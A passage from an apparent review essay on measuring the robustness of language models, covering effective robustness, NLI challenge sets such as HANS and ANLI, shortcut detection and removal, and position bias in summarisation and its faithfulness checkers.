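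Comparing models with different cutoffs could help to separate these causes. If the new items are simply harder, a model whose training data include that period should also do worse on them. If only the models with earlier cutoffs do worse, memorisation or outdated knowledge is more likely. Three of the models in *Puzzling-Bench* have a stated cutoff in June 2026 and could be used for this comparison, though only a very large difference would be detectable with 56 puzzles.

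The size of the effect depends on the task. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) asked models to forecast events and found their accuracy 5 to 26 percentage points higher when the outcome was known before their training cutoff. A model trained on news of an event can recall the outcome instead of forecasting it. The models' ranking on all 208 questions also agreed only moderately with their ranking on 94 later ones, with a rank correlation of 0.53. The study attributes this difference to contamination, but with 94 questions, models of similar ability would change places by chance, and 46 of the 94 came from an additional collection.

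By contrast, *Test of Time* (2025) found no consistent drop in accuracy after the cutoff on synthesised mathematics and physics questions that covered 26 months, and in several cases accuracy rose slightly. A model can work out the answer to such a question without having read it. Because the questions were synthesised, a model that had seen the underlying material might also never have seen it in that form. Stable accuracy across the cutoff therefore suggests that the model was not relying on memorised answers to those questions, but it does not show that the model has memorised nothing else.

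### Do artificial edits predict natural shifts?

Typing errors are much easier to make than new test sets, so it would be convenient if robustness to typing errors implied robustness to new test sets. In the best-known study of this question, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions, some with artificial changes such as blur and some with new photographs.

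They first had to separate robustness from ordinary skill. Suppose model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on shifted data, while model B scores 90% and 76%. A user who wants the best results on the shifted data should choose B. But B was ten points ahead on the ordinary test and is now ahead by one, so its higher score on the shifted data is no evidence that it copes better with the shift. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

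$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the ordinary and shifted accuracies of model f, and β is the shifted accuracy that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy typically reach. If that is 68% for models like A and 80% for models like B, then A is 7 points above expectation and B is 4 points below.

Models' robustness cannot be compared by their drops in score alone. In the SQuAD study, a model with one more point on the ordinary test had on average 1.36 more points on Amazon reviews, so better models had smaller drops without being especially robust. It is fairer to compare models with similar ordinary scores, such as two versions of XLNet that scored 95.1 and 94.9. On Amazon reviews, they scored 81.7 and 85.7 respectively.

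After controlling for ordinary accuracy, Taori and colleagues found little connection between robustness to natural shifts and robustness to artificial ones. Effective robustness on a new set of photographs had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. This may be partly because hardly any model had much effective robustness on the new photographs, which left little variation to predict. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, though not in every case.

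Artificial changes have helped in some cases, however. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training on artificially blurred images improved performance on photographs that really were blurred. Taori and colleagues themselves report that a method based on artificial changes gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renderings of objects. Artificial changes seem most likely to help when they resemble the differences in the data on which the model will be used.

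There is less evidence for text. Taori and colleagues cite an earlier study by Belinkov and Bisk that compared artificial and natural one-word substitutions and found limited transfer between them. A 2021 survey, *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, still called for more work on the connection. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), which surveys the BOSS results, reports that language models with higher ordinary scores also do better on shifted text, so tests on text also need to control for ordinary accuracy.

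Miller and colleagues also tested their models on paragraphs with an added sentence that resembles an answer but does not change the correct one. The models' ordinary scores explained 73% of the variation in their scores on these paragraphs when an attacker chose the worst of up to five such sentences, and 79% when the choice was random. Ordinary scores explained 97%, 90% and 89% of the variation on the newspaper, Reddit and Amazon questions, respectively. Models differed in their resistance to distracting sentences in ways that their ordinary scores did not predict, but those differences can have had only a modest effect on the natural test sets. This evidence is indirect, because the study did not correlate resistance to distracting sentences with performance on the natural test sets.

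The amount of editing may also matter. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) compares artificial edits with natural ones in reading comprehension and applies the artificial edits at a rate of 30%, the default in a popular software library. Few people make errors that often. A tester who wants artificial typing errors to resemble those of real users could first count how many errors those users make.

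Repeating the study by Taori and colleagues with current language models would be difficult, because an ordinary score is meaningful only if the model has not trained on the test. Scores on the public development set and the hidden test set closely matched for all but three of the SQuAD models, whose developers turned out to have trained them on the development set. If the training data were secret, a model with a score inflated in this way would wrongly appear to lack robustness.

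## What have challenge sets for natural language inference shown?

A drop in score on text from a new source doesn't show which difference between the sources caused it. NLI researchers have mostly started instead with a shortcut they suspect models of using, then built a challenge set on which that shortcut leads to wrong answers.

Much of the suspicion comes from a classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone, which labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly. On MNLI, a classifier trained the same way scored 53.9% on the test set from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on the test set from different genres. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 35.4% and 35.2%. Negation was one of several clues the classifier could use. "Sleeping" suggested contradiction, because it conflicts with almost any activity in a photograph. Words like "tall"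 and "sad" suggested a neutral label, because crowd workers often wrote neutral sentences by adding a plausible detail. Length also helped, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words and punctuation marks in total were neutral.

These scores show that the clues exist, but a model that reads both sentences might not rely on them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split each test set into easy pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI pairs from familiar genres, it scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones.

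The clues probably don't account for the whole gap. Pairs with a wrong or debatable label are more likely to end up in the hard group, where they lower every model's score. The hard group also has its own clues. Because the contradictions containing "no" went into the easy group, most of the hard group's hypotheses with "no" are neutral or entailed, so the word becomes evidence against contradiction.

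### Changing a word or adding a phrase

The oldest NLI challenge set, FraCaS, predates the shortcut problem. A European project of the same name published it in 1996, the same year as *TSNLP*. It has 346 hand-written inference problems in nine groups. The first problem pairs the premise "An Italian became the world's greatest tenor" with the question of whether there was an Italian who became the world's greatest tenor. Linguists chose the problems to cover what a theory of meaning should explain, such as quantifiers, plurals and comparatives. The groups vary widely in size, with 80 problems on quantifiers but only 8 on verbs, so a model's score on some of them is weak evidence of its ability.

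In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018), Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg created hypotheses more automatically, by replacing one word or short phrase in premises from SNLI's training data. Changing "saxophone" to "electric guitar" in "The man is holding a saxophone" gives a contradiction, and changing "sad" to "unhappy" gives an entailment. Three standard models that scored 85% to 88% on SNLI's test set scored 52% to 66% on the 8,193 new pairs. A fourth model, which could look up relations between words in the dictionary-like database WordNet, scored 83.5%.

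About 87% of the new pairs are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten all four models. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of vocabulary, but the low scores imply that the models often gave another answer when two sentences differed by a single word, as if near-identical wording counted against a contradiction.

In the same year, Naik and colleagues published *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, a set of tests for MNLI models. Some tests require a particular ability, such as recognising antonyms or comparing quantities. Others add a phrase that is irrelevant to the answer or introduce spelling errors. The best of their six models on MNLI had these approximate scores:

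| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 74% |
| One word replaced by its antonym | 15% |
| Statements about quantities | 21% |
| "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 47% |
| "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 40% |
| "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 48% |
| Spelling errors | 51% |

Naik and colleagues added the phrase "and false is not true" to test whether a model treats negation as a sign of contradiction. The model's accuracy fell by 34 points, but it also fell by 27 when the added phrase had no negation. Only about seven points can therefore be due to the negation itself. The rest comes from adding an odd, irrelevant phrase, though a reader who saw only the first result would blame negation for the whole drop.

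### HANS and the overlap shortcut

Crowd workers seem to have written many of SNLI's entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses contained only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model trained on this data could learn that shared words mean entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested models for three versions of this rule with a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

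| Heuristic | What it assumes the premise entails | A pair it gets wrong | MNLI pairs for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." → "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 and 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." → "The actor danced." | 1,274 and 72 |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." → "The artist slept." | 1,004 and 58 |

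Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so a pair counted for one is also counted for those above it. The counts come from MNLI's training data, where the heuristics are nearly always right. Even the exceptions do little to teach a model not to use them. In 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, only the premise has a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever it sees that pattern.

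McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. Each template has 1,000 pairs, so HANS has 30,000 in total. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, like "The book read the student". Where a template depends on how a verb behaves, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MNLI's training data.

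HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction can be hard to tell apart. If the premise is "The judge helped the actor", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" is neutral, since the actor may have helped the judge too, but many readers would assume that he didn't. McCoy and colleagues therefore counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.

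Half of the pairs in HANS are entailed, so a model that always answers "entailment" gets 15,000 of the 30,000 pairs right and scores 50%. Random guessing between the two labels also scores about 50%, but its errors fall evenly on entailed and non-entailed pairs. An overall score near 50% could come from either strategy, so separate scores for each label are needed to tell them apart.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. One ignored word order, one read the words in sequence, one used a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and the last was BERT. All four were almost always right on the entailed pairs. On the non-entailed pairs they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have been right at least half the time. Scores so far below chance suggest that the models were consistently applying a wrong rule.

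The first two models scored near zero on the non-entailed pairs for all three heuristics. The grammar-based model did best on subsequences, and BERT did best on the other two, though still well below chance. BERT's scores also varied within heuristics. It got 39% right for pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. For premises like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it got 49% right when the hypothesis was "The doctor resigned" and 0% when it was "The lawyer danced".

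The 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS are closer to 30 separate tests, because sentences from the same template are very similar. Some of the sentences are also unnatural, such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker". But people do write passives and "if" clauses. The overlap shortcut is also a practical risk for tools that use NLI models to check summaries, because a false summary can reuse the article's words.

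### Is the training data or the model to blame?

McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training data. Earlier tests had shown that BERT could match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object, yet it scored 0% on examples with the subject and object swapped. It seems to have had the grammatical information but not learned from MNLI to use it. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to the training data, the models' failures became less severe. Model design also matters, because the grammar-based model learned more than the other models from the same data.

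Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed a more general test in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019). They trained an existing model a little further on at most a few hundred challenge examples, then tested it on the rest of the challenge set and on the original test set. There are three possible outcomes:

- The model's challenge score rises almost to its original score, which it keeps. The original training data probably lacked such examples.
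- The challenge score stays low. The model may be unable to learn the ability, at least from so few examples.
- The challenge score rises but the original score falls. The two datasets probably conflict, for example because the challenge set has its own quirks.

Researchers further trained two NLI models of the time on examples from the stress tests. This largely removed the drops in accuracy caused by adding "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, but did little for spelling errors or lengthened premises. On the quantity test, the models improved but got worse on MNLI, and a few simple rules could solve most of that test.

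The method is useful and takes little effort, but it is easy to overrate a recovery. A model that has seen "and false is not true" a few hundred times may have learned to ignore that phrase and nothing else about negation. Training on HANS-like pairs has the same problem. A better check would train the model on challenge examples and test it on a differently worded set that targets the same weakness.

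A further experiment shows that a model's design and training data don't fully determine how it performs on HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the random order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, but their scores on HANS pairs with swapped subject and object ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

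The 0% that the first HANS study found for BERT on those pairs therefore describes only one training run. A single run can show that ordinary training allows a weakness, but not that every model of that type will have it. Comparing two models on HANS also requires more than one run of each, even with 30,000 pairs, because adding test items does not reduce the variation between runs.

The successful and unsuccessful runs seem to have found different solutions, rather than the same solution at different stages. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss, which measures its error on the training data. Many parameter settings give a low loss, and they can form separate "basins", like valleys with a ridge between them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues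 on the same 100 models. Dividing the models by basin gave almost the same two groups as dividing them by their success on HANS's lexical overlap pairs. One group used grammatical information, and the other treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. A developer cannot tell from an MNLI score which group a new model belongs to.

### Finding shortcuts and weakening them

HANS tests only the shortcuts its makers thought of. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the search for shortcuts. GPT-4o reads unlabelled MNLI pairs and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as "the sentences share more than two words". The procedure keeps patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of patterns.

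A pattern can predict a label even if no model uses it. To test whether a model does, UNMASK has GPT-4o edit examples to remove the pattern while preserving the right answer, then measures how far the tested model's probability for the associated label falls. A second language model checks that each edit preserves the right answer, and in a human audit, 94 of 100 accepted edits had done so. Of the ten patterns tested this way, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. These included word overlap as a sign of entailment and negation as a sign of contradiction.

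The pattern most strongly associated with its label paired "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model relied on it. But they had only 27 usable edits for that pattern, and by their own calculation the test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The edits often remove several patterns at once, so the effect measured for one pattern may partly come from another.

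They then tried several ways of making the models rely less on the patterns. The most successful on HANS trains a small model that sees only the patterns, and combines its predictions with those of the main model during training. If the small model already gets an example right, the main model gains little by learning the same shortcut. The method also gives extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label, such as high overlap without entailment. These are average accuracies on HANS over three runs:

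| Model | All pairs | Non-entailed overlap | Non-entailed subsequence | Non-entailed constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52.4 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| BERT with the remedy | 65.0 | 55.5 | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| RoBERTa | 74.5 | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 |
| RoBERTa with the remedy | 78.6 | 90.2 | 39.8 | 55.2 |

Without the remedy, BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but did little better on HANS than a model that always answers "entailment". The remedy lowered its MNLI score by no more than 1.2 points and helped a great deal with overlap. It helped much less with subsequences, where BERT still got about four in five non-entailed pairs wrong. Making a model less willing to infer entailment from shared words doesn't teach it which noun is the subject of a verb.

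Some of the gain may also have come with a loss of accuracy on entailed pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava report that nearly all the methods kept accuracy above 97% on those pairs. But the six parts of HANS are the same size, so BERT's overall score of 65.0% and its three scores on non-entailed pairs imply about 93.5% on entailed pairs, down from about 99.4%.

Results still vary widely between runs. A simpler version of the remedy gave BERT 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4% on non-entailed overlap pairs in its three runs, an average of 54.3%. Three less demanding ways of finding patterns led to scores of about 40%, all higher than the 37.4% run. Ravuru and Srivastava ran each of these alternatives only once, and they acknowledge that the comparison is only a rough guide.

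Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, which could make them rely more on shortcuts. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, trained one copy of Llama 2 7B to classify MNLI pairs and another to write similar pairs. They then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 of the generated pairs, expecting its MNLI score to rise and its HANS score to fall. This happened consistently for only one of six starting points, a classifier first trained on 20,000 MNLI pairs. HANS scores also fell at times for the classifier trained on all of MNLI, but not steadily.

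Zhang and Pavlick's counts suggest that ordinary output from the generator did not reliably strengthen the shortcut because it hardly changed the link between word overlap and entailment. Among pairs whose hypothesis used only words from the premise, 90% were entailed in MNLI's training data and 92% in the generated data, although such pairs were more than twice as common in the generated data. Synthetic data can strengthen the shortcut, however. When Zhang and Pavlick selected generated pairs so that every entailed pair had full overlap and no other pair did, accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs fell towards zero. HANS scores vary so much between runs that small differences between the settings mean little.

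### Writing examples to fool a model

People can also look for failures without first guessing the shortcut. Nie and colleagues did this to build the ANLI dataset, introduced in *Adversarial NLI* (2020). They gave each crowd worker a short passage and a label, such as contradiction, and asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would get wrong. The worker saw the model's answer at once and could try again. If the model failed, other people checked that the hypothesis fitted the label.

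Workers wrote examples in three rounds, trying to fool BERT in the first and versions of RoBERTa in the other two. After each of the first two rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples. Workers succeeded on about 18% of attempts in the first round and about 8% in the second. The test sets for the three rounds have 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 examples. A large RoBERTa model trained on all the rounds and several older datasets scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on them, where guessing would score about 33%.

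Dynabench (Kiela et al., 2021) turned this procedure into a public website, starting with NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. When models improve, the organisers can start a new round with a better model in the loop, so the test doesn't stay fixed while developers tune their models to it.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman and Dahl objected to building tests only from examples that fool one model. Such tests leave out whatever that model already does well, including skills essential to the task, so a new model could lack those skills without scoring lower. They also favour models that make different mistakes from the one used to select the examples, whether or not those models are better overall.

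The scores in *UNMASK* illustrate the second problem. Ravuru and Srivastava trained small versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI with the simpler remedy, then tested both on ANLI. On MNLI, RoBERTa scored 87.3% and BERT scored 83.7%. RoBERTa also led in the first ANLI round, by 31.8% to 22.9%, where workers had written the examples to fool BERT. In the second round, where workers had written the examples to fool RoBERTa, it scored 27.4%, slightly below BERT's 28.4%.

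In the Dynabench paper, Kiela and colleagues accept that adversarial collection can produce unnatural data. They recommend combining adversarial data with data collected in other ways, to measure both average and worst-case performance. They also suggest varying the models that people try to fool. They cite work on question answering in which training only on adversarial examples made models worse on ordinary ones, while training on both kinds did not.

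That is a good answer for anyone who wants to find faults or collect training data, but an ANLI score still doesn't measure how well a model does NLI in general, and Bowman and Dahl are right that a leaderboard should not use it that way. Ranking models by ANLI score is least fair to the models used to select the examples and to models similar to them.

### Larger models

Current chatbots can do NLI without special training. A user describes the task in a prompt, often with a few solved examples. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, gave five models eight solved examples each and tested them on four samples of up to 500 pairs per dataset. The average accuracies were:

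| Model | SNLI | HANS | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 88.1 | 70.7 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8 | 86.9 | 74.0 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2 | 73.1 | 69.2 | 61.7 | 59.5 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85.5 | 81.0 | 70.3 | 60.3 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 59.6 | 74.7 | 55.9 | 49.1 | 49.9 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and comparable scores for 2026 models are hard to find. Even so, they did much better than BERT on HANS, and GPT-4o scored 12 and 17 points higher than the 2020 RoBERTa model on the last two ANLI rounds. GPT-4o scored slightly lower on the first round, but RoBERTa had been trained on more than 160,000 ANLI examples, while GPT-4o was given eight.

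GPT-4o may still use the overlap shortcut despite scoring 88% on HANS. Even if it got every entailed pair right, it would be wrong on 24% of the non-entailed pairs. Honda and Oka give only the overall accuracy, so the pattern of its errors is unknown. The HANS and SNLI columns are also not directly comparable, because HANS has two labels and SNLI has three. DeepSeek's 74.7% on HANS is about 25 points above guessing, and its 59.6% on SNLI is about 26 points above guessing.

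Honda and Oka then added explanations to the solved examples, giving a possible justification for every label, right or wrong. The model had to write its own justification for each label before choosing an answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on HANS rose from 73.1% to 85.4%, and GPT-4o gained about six points on each ANLI round, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on SNLI fell from 89.8% to 82.7%. A prompt can thus supply part of what BERT seemed to lack, and a low score on HANS may be due as much to the prompt as to the model.

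Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, argue that large models still depend heavily on surface features. They tested seven models on five NLI datasets containing metaphors, then had another language model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally. The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, averaged 92.1% on the original pairs and 85.9% on the literal ones, even though the literal pairs should have been easier if metaphor were the difficulty. The rewritten pairs were longer and had less word overlap. They conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect the models' performance more than metaphor does.

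The experiment gives only weak support for that conclusion. Some rewrites changed the right answer while the test kept the old label. In one, "She was Channel's muse" became a statement that she worked as a model, which no longer entails that she was a muse, so Qwen's correct answer was marked wrong. Other rewrites still contained metaphors. The researchers don't give the number of errors of each kind, so readers can't tell how much of the drop comes from overlap. Accuracy also doesn't follow overlap closely across the five original datasets, since the one with the longest and least similar sentences had the third-highest score.

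The overlap effect they describe is also quite different from the shortcut in HANS. In one example, the premise is "Came the Spring with all its blunder", and the hypothesis replaces "blunder" with "splendor". A model that took shared words as a sign of entailment would get this wrong, but Qwen correctly rejected the entailment. It failed only after the rewriting had made the two sentences less alike, probably because the important difference is easier to find when the sentences are nearly identical. If so, low overlap makes the task harder for large models, whereas high overlap led BERT to the wrong answer.

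### Public answers and disputed labels

Progress on these tests is also hard to measure because large models may have been trained on them. HANS and the code that generates it have been on GitHub since 2019, and the ANLI answers are public too.

Testers can easily fill the HANS templates with new nouns and verbs and compare a model's scores on the old and new sentences. A lower score on the new ones would suggest that the model had memorised the old ones. The model could still have learned the templates themselves, so testers would also need new constructions that contradict the same heuristics. ANLI has no templates, so people would have to write another round to produce a fresh version.

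The other limit is that people often disagree about the right label. When five people labelled the same SNLI pair, all five agreed only 58% of the time, and the official label is the majority's choice. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected about 50 judgements per pair for *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019) and found that many disagreements persisted. Readers differ in how much they are willing to assume, and NLI instructions that ask for an ordinary reader's inference don't specify how much that reader would assume.

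This limits how high a model can be expected to score. On the 100 unedited MNLI pairs that Wang and colleagues checked, a model that always agreed with the annotators' majority would have scored 85%, about the same as BERT's 84.6% on MNLI as a whole. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that a difference of a few points between strong models may reflect how well they match the original annotators' habits as much as their skill at inference.

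Debatable labels are less likely in HANS because its labels follow from grammar and it merges the two labels that people most easily confuse. They are more likely in ANLI because its workers were looking for disagreements with a model, which a debatable label can produce, although human checks should have removed many such cases. Honda and Oka found one that remained. GPT-4o inferred from a film's Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film that the film was not in English, and the official label marked this inference as wrong.

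One remedy is to keep every annotator's label, not just the majority label. ChaosNLI (2020) has 100 human labels for each of several thousand pairs, most of which had already divided annotators. If 60 people chose "entailment" and 40 chose "neutral", a tester can check whether the model's probabilities show a similar split. Ravuru and Srivastava used ChaosNLI to choose the model that checked their edits. The model they chose agreed with the majority label on 80.3% of 1,350 pairs. For many of the remaining pairs, a large minority of people would also have rejected the majority label.

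## How are summarisation systems, and the tools that check them, tested?

An NLI example has only three possible labels, but a news article has many acceptable summaries, and judging one properly means reading the article too. For large tests, researchers therefore often use a checker, a program that reads the article and the summary and scores how faithful the summary is. The checker can also be wrong, so it needs to be tested separately from the summariser. If faithfulness scores fall as articles get longer, for example, the summariser may be adding more unsupported claims, or the checker may be failing to find the supporting evidence.

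### Five properties of a news summary

Goel and colleagues used Robustness Gym to slice CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news articles with short reference summaries. Most of their slices depend on how the reference relates to the article. For an article A and a reference S, two of the properties compare the words:

$$\text{abstractiveness} = 1 - \text{ROUGE}_{\text{precision}}(A, S) \qquad \text{distillation} = 1 - \text{ROUGE}_{\text{recall}}(A, S)$$

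Precision is the share of the reference's words that occur in the article, and recall is the share of the article's words that occur in the reference. An abstractive reference uses new wording, and a highly distilled one leaves out most of the article. Abstractiveness is essentially the complement of coverage, a measure Grusky and colleagues introduced in 2018.

The other three properties describe where the reference's content comes from. For each of the N sentences in the reference, match(j) is the number of the article sentence that sentence j most resembles. Then

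$$\text{position} = \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{match}(j) \qquad \text{dispersion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\text{match}(j) - \mu)^2$$

Ordering is the Spearman rank correlation between the match numbers and 1, 2, …, N. It is 1 if the reference keeps the article's order and −1 if the reference reverses that order.

Take an invented article of five sentences:

1. The council met on Monday.
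2. Residents demanded longer library hours.
3. Councillors discussed parking.
4. The council closed the library.
5. It opened in 1931.

The reference is "The council closed the library. Residents had wanted longer hours." Its first sentence matches sentence 4 of the article, and its second matches sentence 2.

| Property | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractiveness | 2 of the reference's 10 words are new ("had", "wanted") | 0.2 |
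| Distillation | the reference leaves out 14 of the article's 22 words | 0.64 |
| Position | (4 + 2) / 2 | 3 |
| Dispersion | ((4 − 3)² + (2 − 3)²) / 2 | 1 |
| Ordering | the later content comes first | −1 |

Several of these properties also depend on length. A 50-word reference cannot contain more than a tenth of a 500-word article, so its distillation is at least 0.9, whatever content the writer chose. Position is measured in sentences from the start of the article, so a slice of references with late positions will tend to contain long articles. Sentence 4 is near the end of this article but would be near the beginning of one with 40 sentences.

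### Seven systems with the same weak spots

Goel and colleagues compared seven systems. The simplest, LEAD-3, copies the first three sentences of the article. NeuSum, BanditSum and JECS also build summaries from the article's own sentences, though JECS shortens them. T5, BART and PEGASUS are neural models that write new text. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words.

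All seven systems did worst on the most distilled examples. The extractive systems, which copy sentences from the article, scored over 9 points lower when the reference summary's content came from late in the article than when it came from early on. The gap was 5.9 points for PEGASUS, which writes new text. But the systems that write new text had no advantage on the most abstractive examples. T5, which is one of them, and LEAD-3, which only copies, both scored 9 points below their own overall averages on those examples.

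ROUGE could produce this result even if T5's summaries were excellent. If 40% of a reference's words do not occur in the article, a system that only copies can match at most 60% of the reference. T5 can use new words, but it gets credit only for those that also appear in the reference. If the reference says "shut" and T5 writes "closed", the word counts as a miss. Distilled examples have a similar problem. When the reference is very short, a summary of normal length contains many unmatched words, which lower its score on the usual version of ROUGE whether or not they are useful.

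Goel and colleagues acknowledge that current metrics may miss meaningful differences between systems. Their results show that the seven systems lose ROUGE points on the same examples. People would have to rate summaries from both ends of each scale, without seeing the reference, to find out whether the lower-scoring summaries are worse.

The gap between early and late content is easier to believe, because news articles usually begin with the main facts. A system trained on them can learn to copy the opening, which works well unless important content appears later. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (2019) had already concluded that news summarisers relied too heavily on this pattern. It also reported that articles with early summary content were often about British politics, while those with late summary content were often about football. Differences in topic may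 therefore explain some of the gap in Robustness Gym's report.

### Does position still matter for language models?

Early chatbots also favoured sentences near the start of an article. *Extractive Summarization via ChatGPT for Faithful Summary Generation* (2023) tested ChatGPT by having it pick sentences from 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles. Its choices came from nearer the start than the sentences that best matched the reference summaries, and giving it solved examples strengthened this tendency.

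Models have more difficulty with the middle of long inputs. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, studied how six models used their input across ten datasets, and built a benchmark called MiddleSum to test remedies. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested whether neglecting the middle leads to false statements as well as omissions. They had models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 summarise sets of documents or the sections of one long document. They scored each summary against each document, and adjusted for how much the summary drew on that document, since a summary that never mentions a document gets little support from it.

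Wan and colleagues found that summaries were most faithful to the beginning and end of the input. When they moved the most important documents to the middle, faithfulness fell. It also fell as they added documents, but past a certain length it rose again because the models focused on the last documents. Telling a model to focus on a particular part of the input helped moderately. Summarising in stages and merging the results made summaries less faithful.

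These measurements depend on a weak checker. Wan and colleagues used MiniCheck, a small model trained to decide whether a document supports a sentence. In their earlier test on eight datasets with human labels, its balanced accuracy averaged 63.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o, reading all the documents at once, scored 64.1%. Averaging over many summaries removes random mistakes, but it would not remove a checker's bias against the middle of the input. GPT-4o may have such a bias, since reordering the documents changed its accuracy by up to 7.8 points, though the largest change was measured on only 90 summaries. Showing the checker one document at a time, as Wan and colleagues did with MiniCheck, avoids the problem because the checker gets no information about where the document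 stood in the input.

Other studies found the same effect, but its size varied. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) had models cite passages as evidence for their summaries, and every base model tended to neglect the middle of the text. The reference summaries drew evenly on the whole text in all but one of the datasets, so the models were not neglecting the middle simply because it was less important. *ARC* (2025) found the same pattern in summaries of long court cases, but the link between position and coverage was weak and mostly not significant in its second dataset.

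*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how similar summaries were to each part of the source. Average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. Between 4.0% and 7.6% of summaries were at least 5% more similar to the beginning than to the middle. To interpret that figure, a reader would also need the percentage that were at least 5% more similar to the middle than to the beginning.

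The most recent evidence suggests that models which reason at length before answering may have largely overcome position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found a pronounced bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, but almost none in DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode. However, the paper tested multiple-choice questions and tasks with several documents, not summaries. A model can find one relevant document in the middle of a set and still leave out the middle when summarising the whole set.

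### Transcripts with mistakes in them

Many summaries are now made from recorded speech, and speech recognition makes mistakes. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) suggests that a language model summarising a meeting can compensate for some of these errors, because the surrounding conversation often makes the right word clear.

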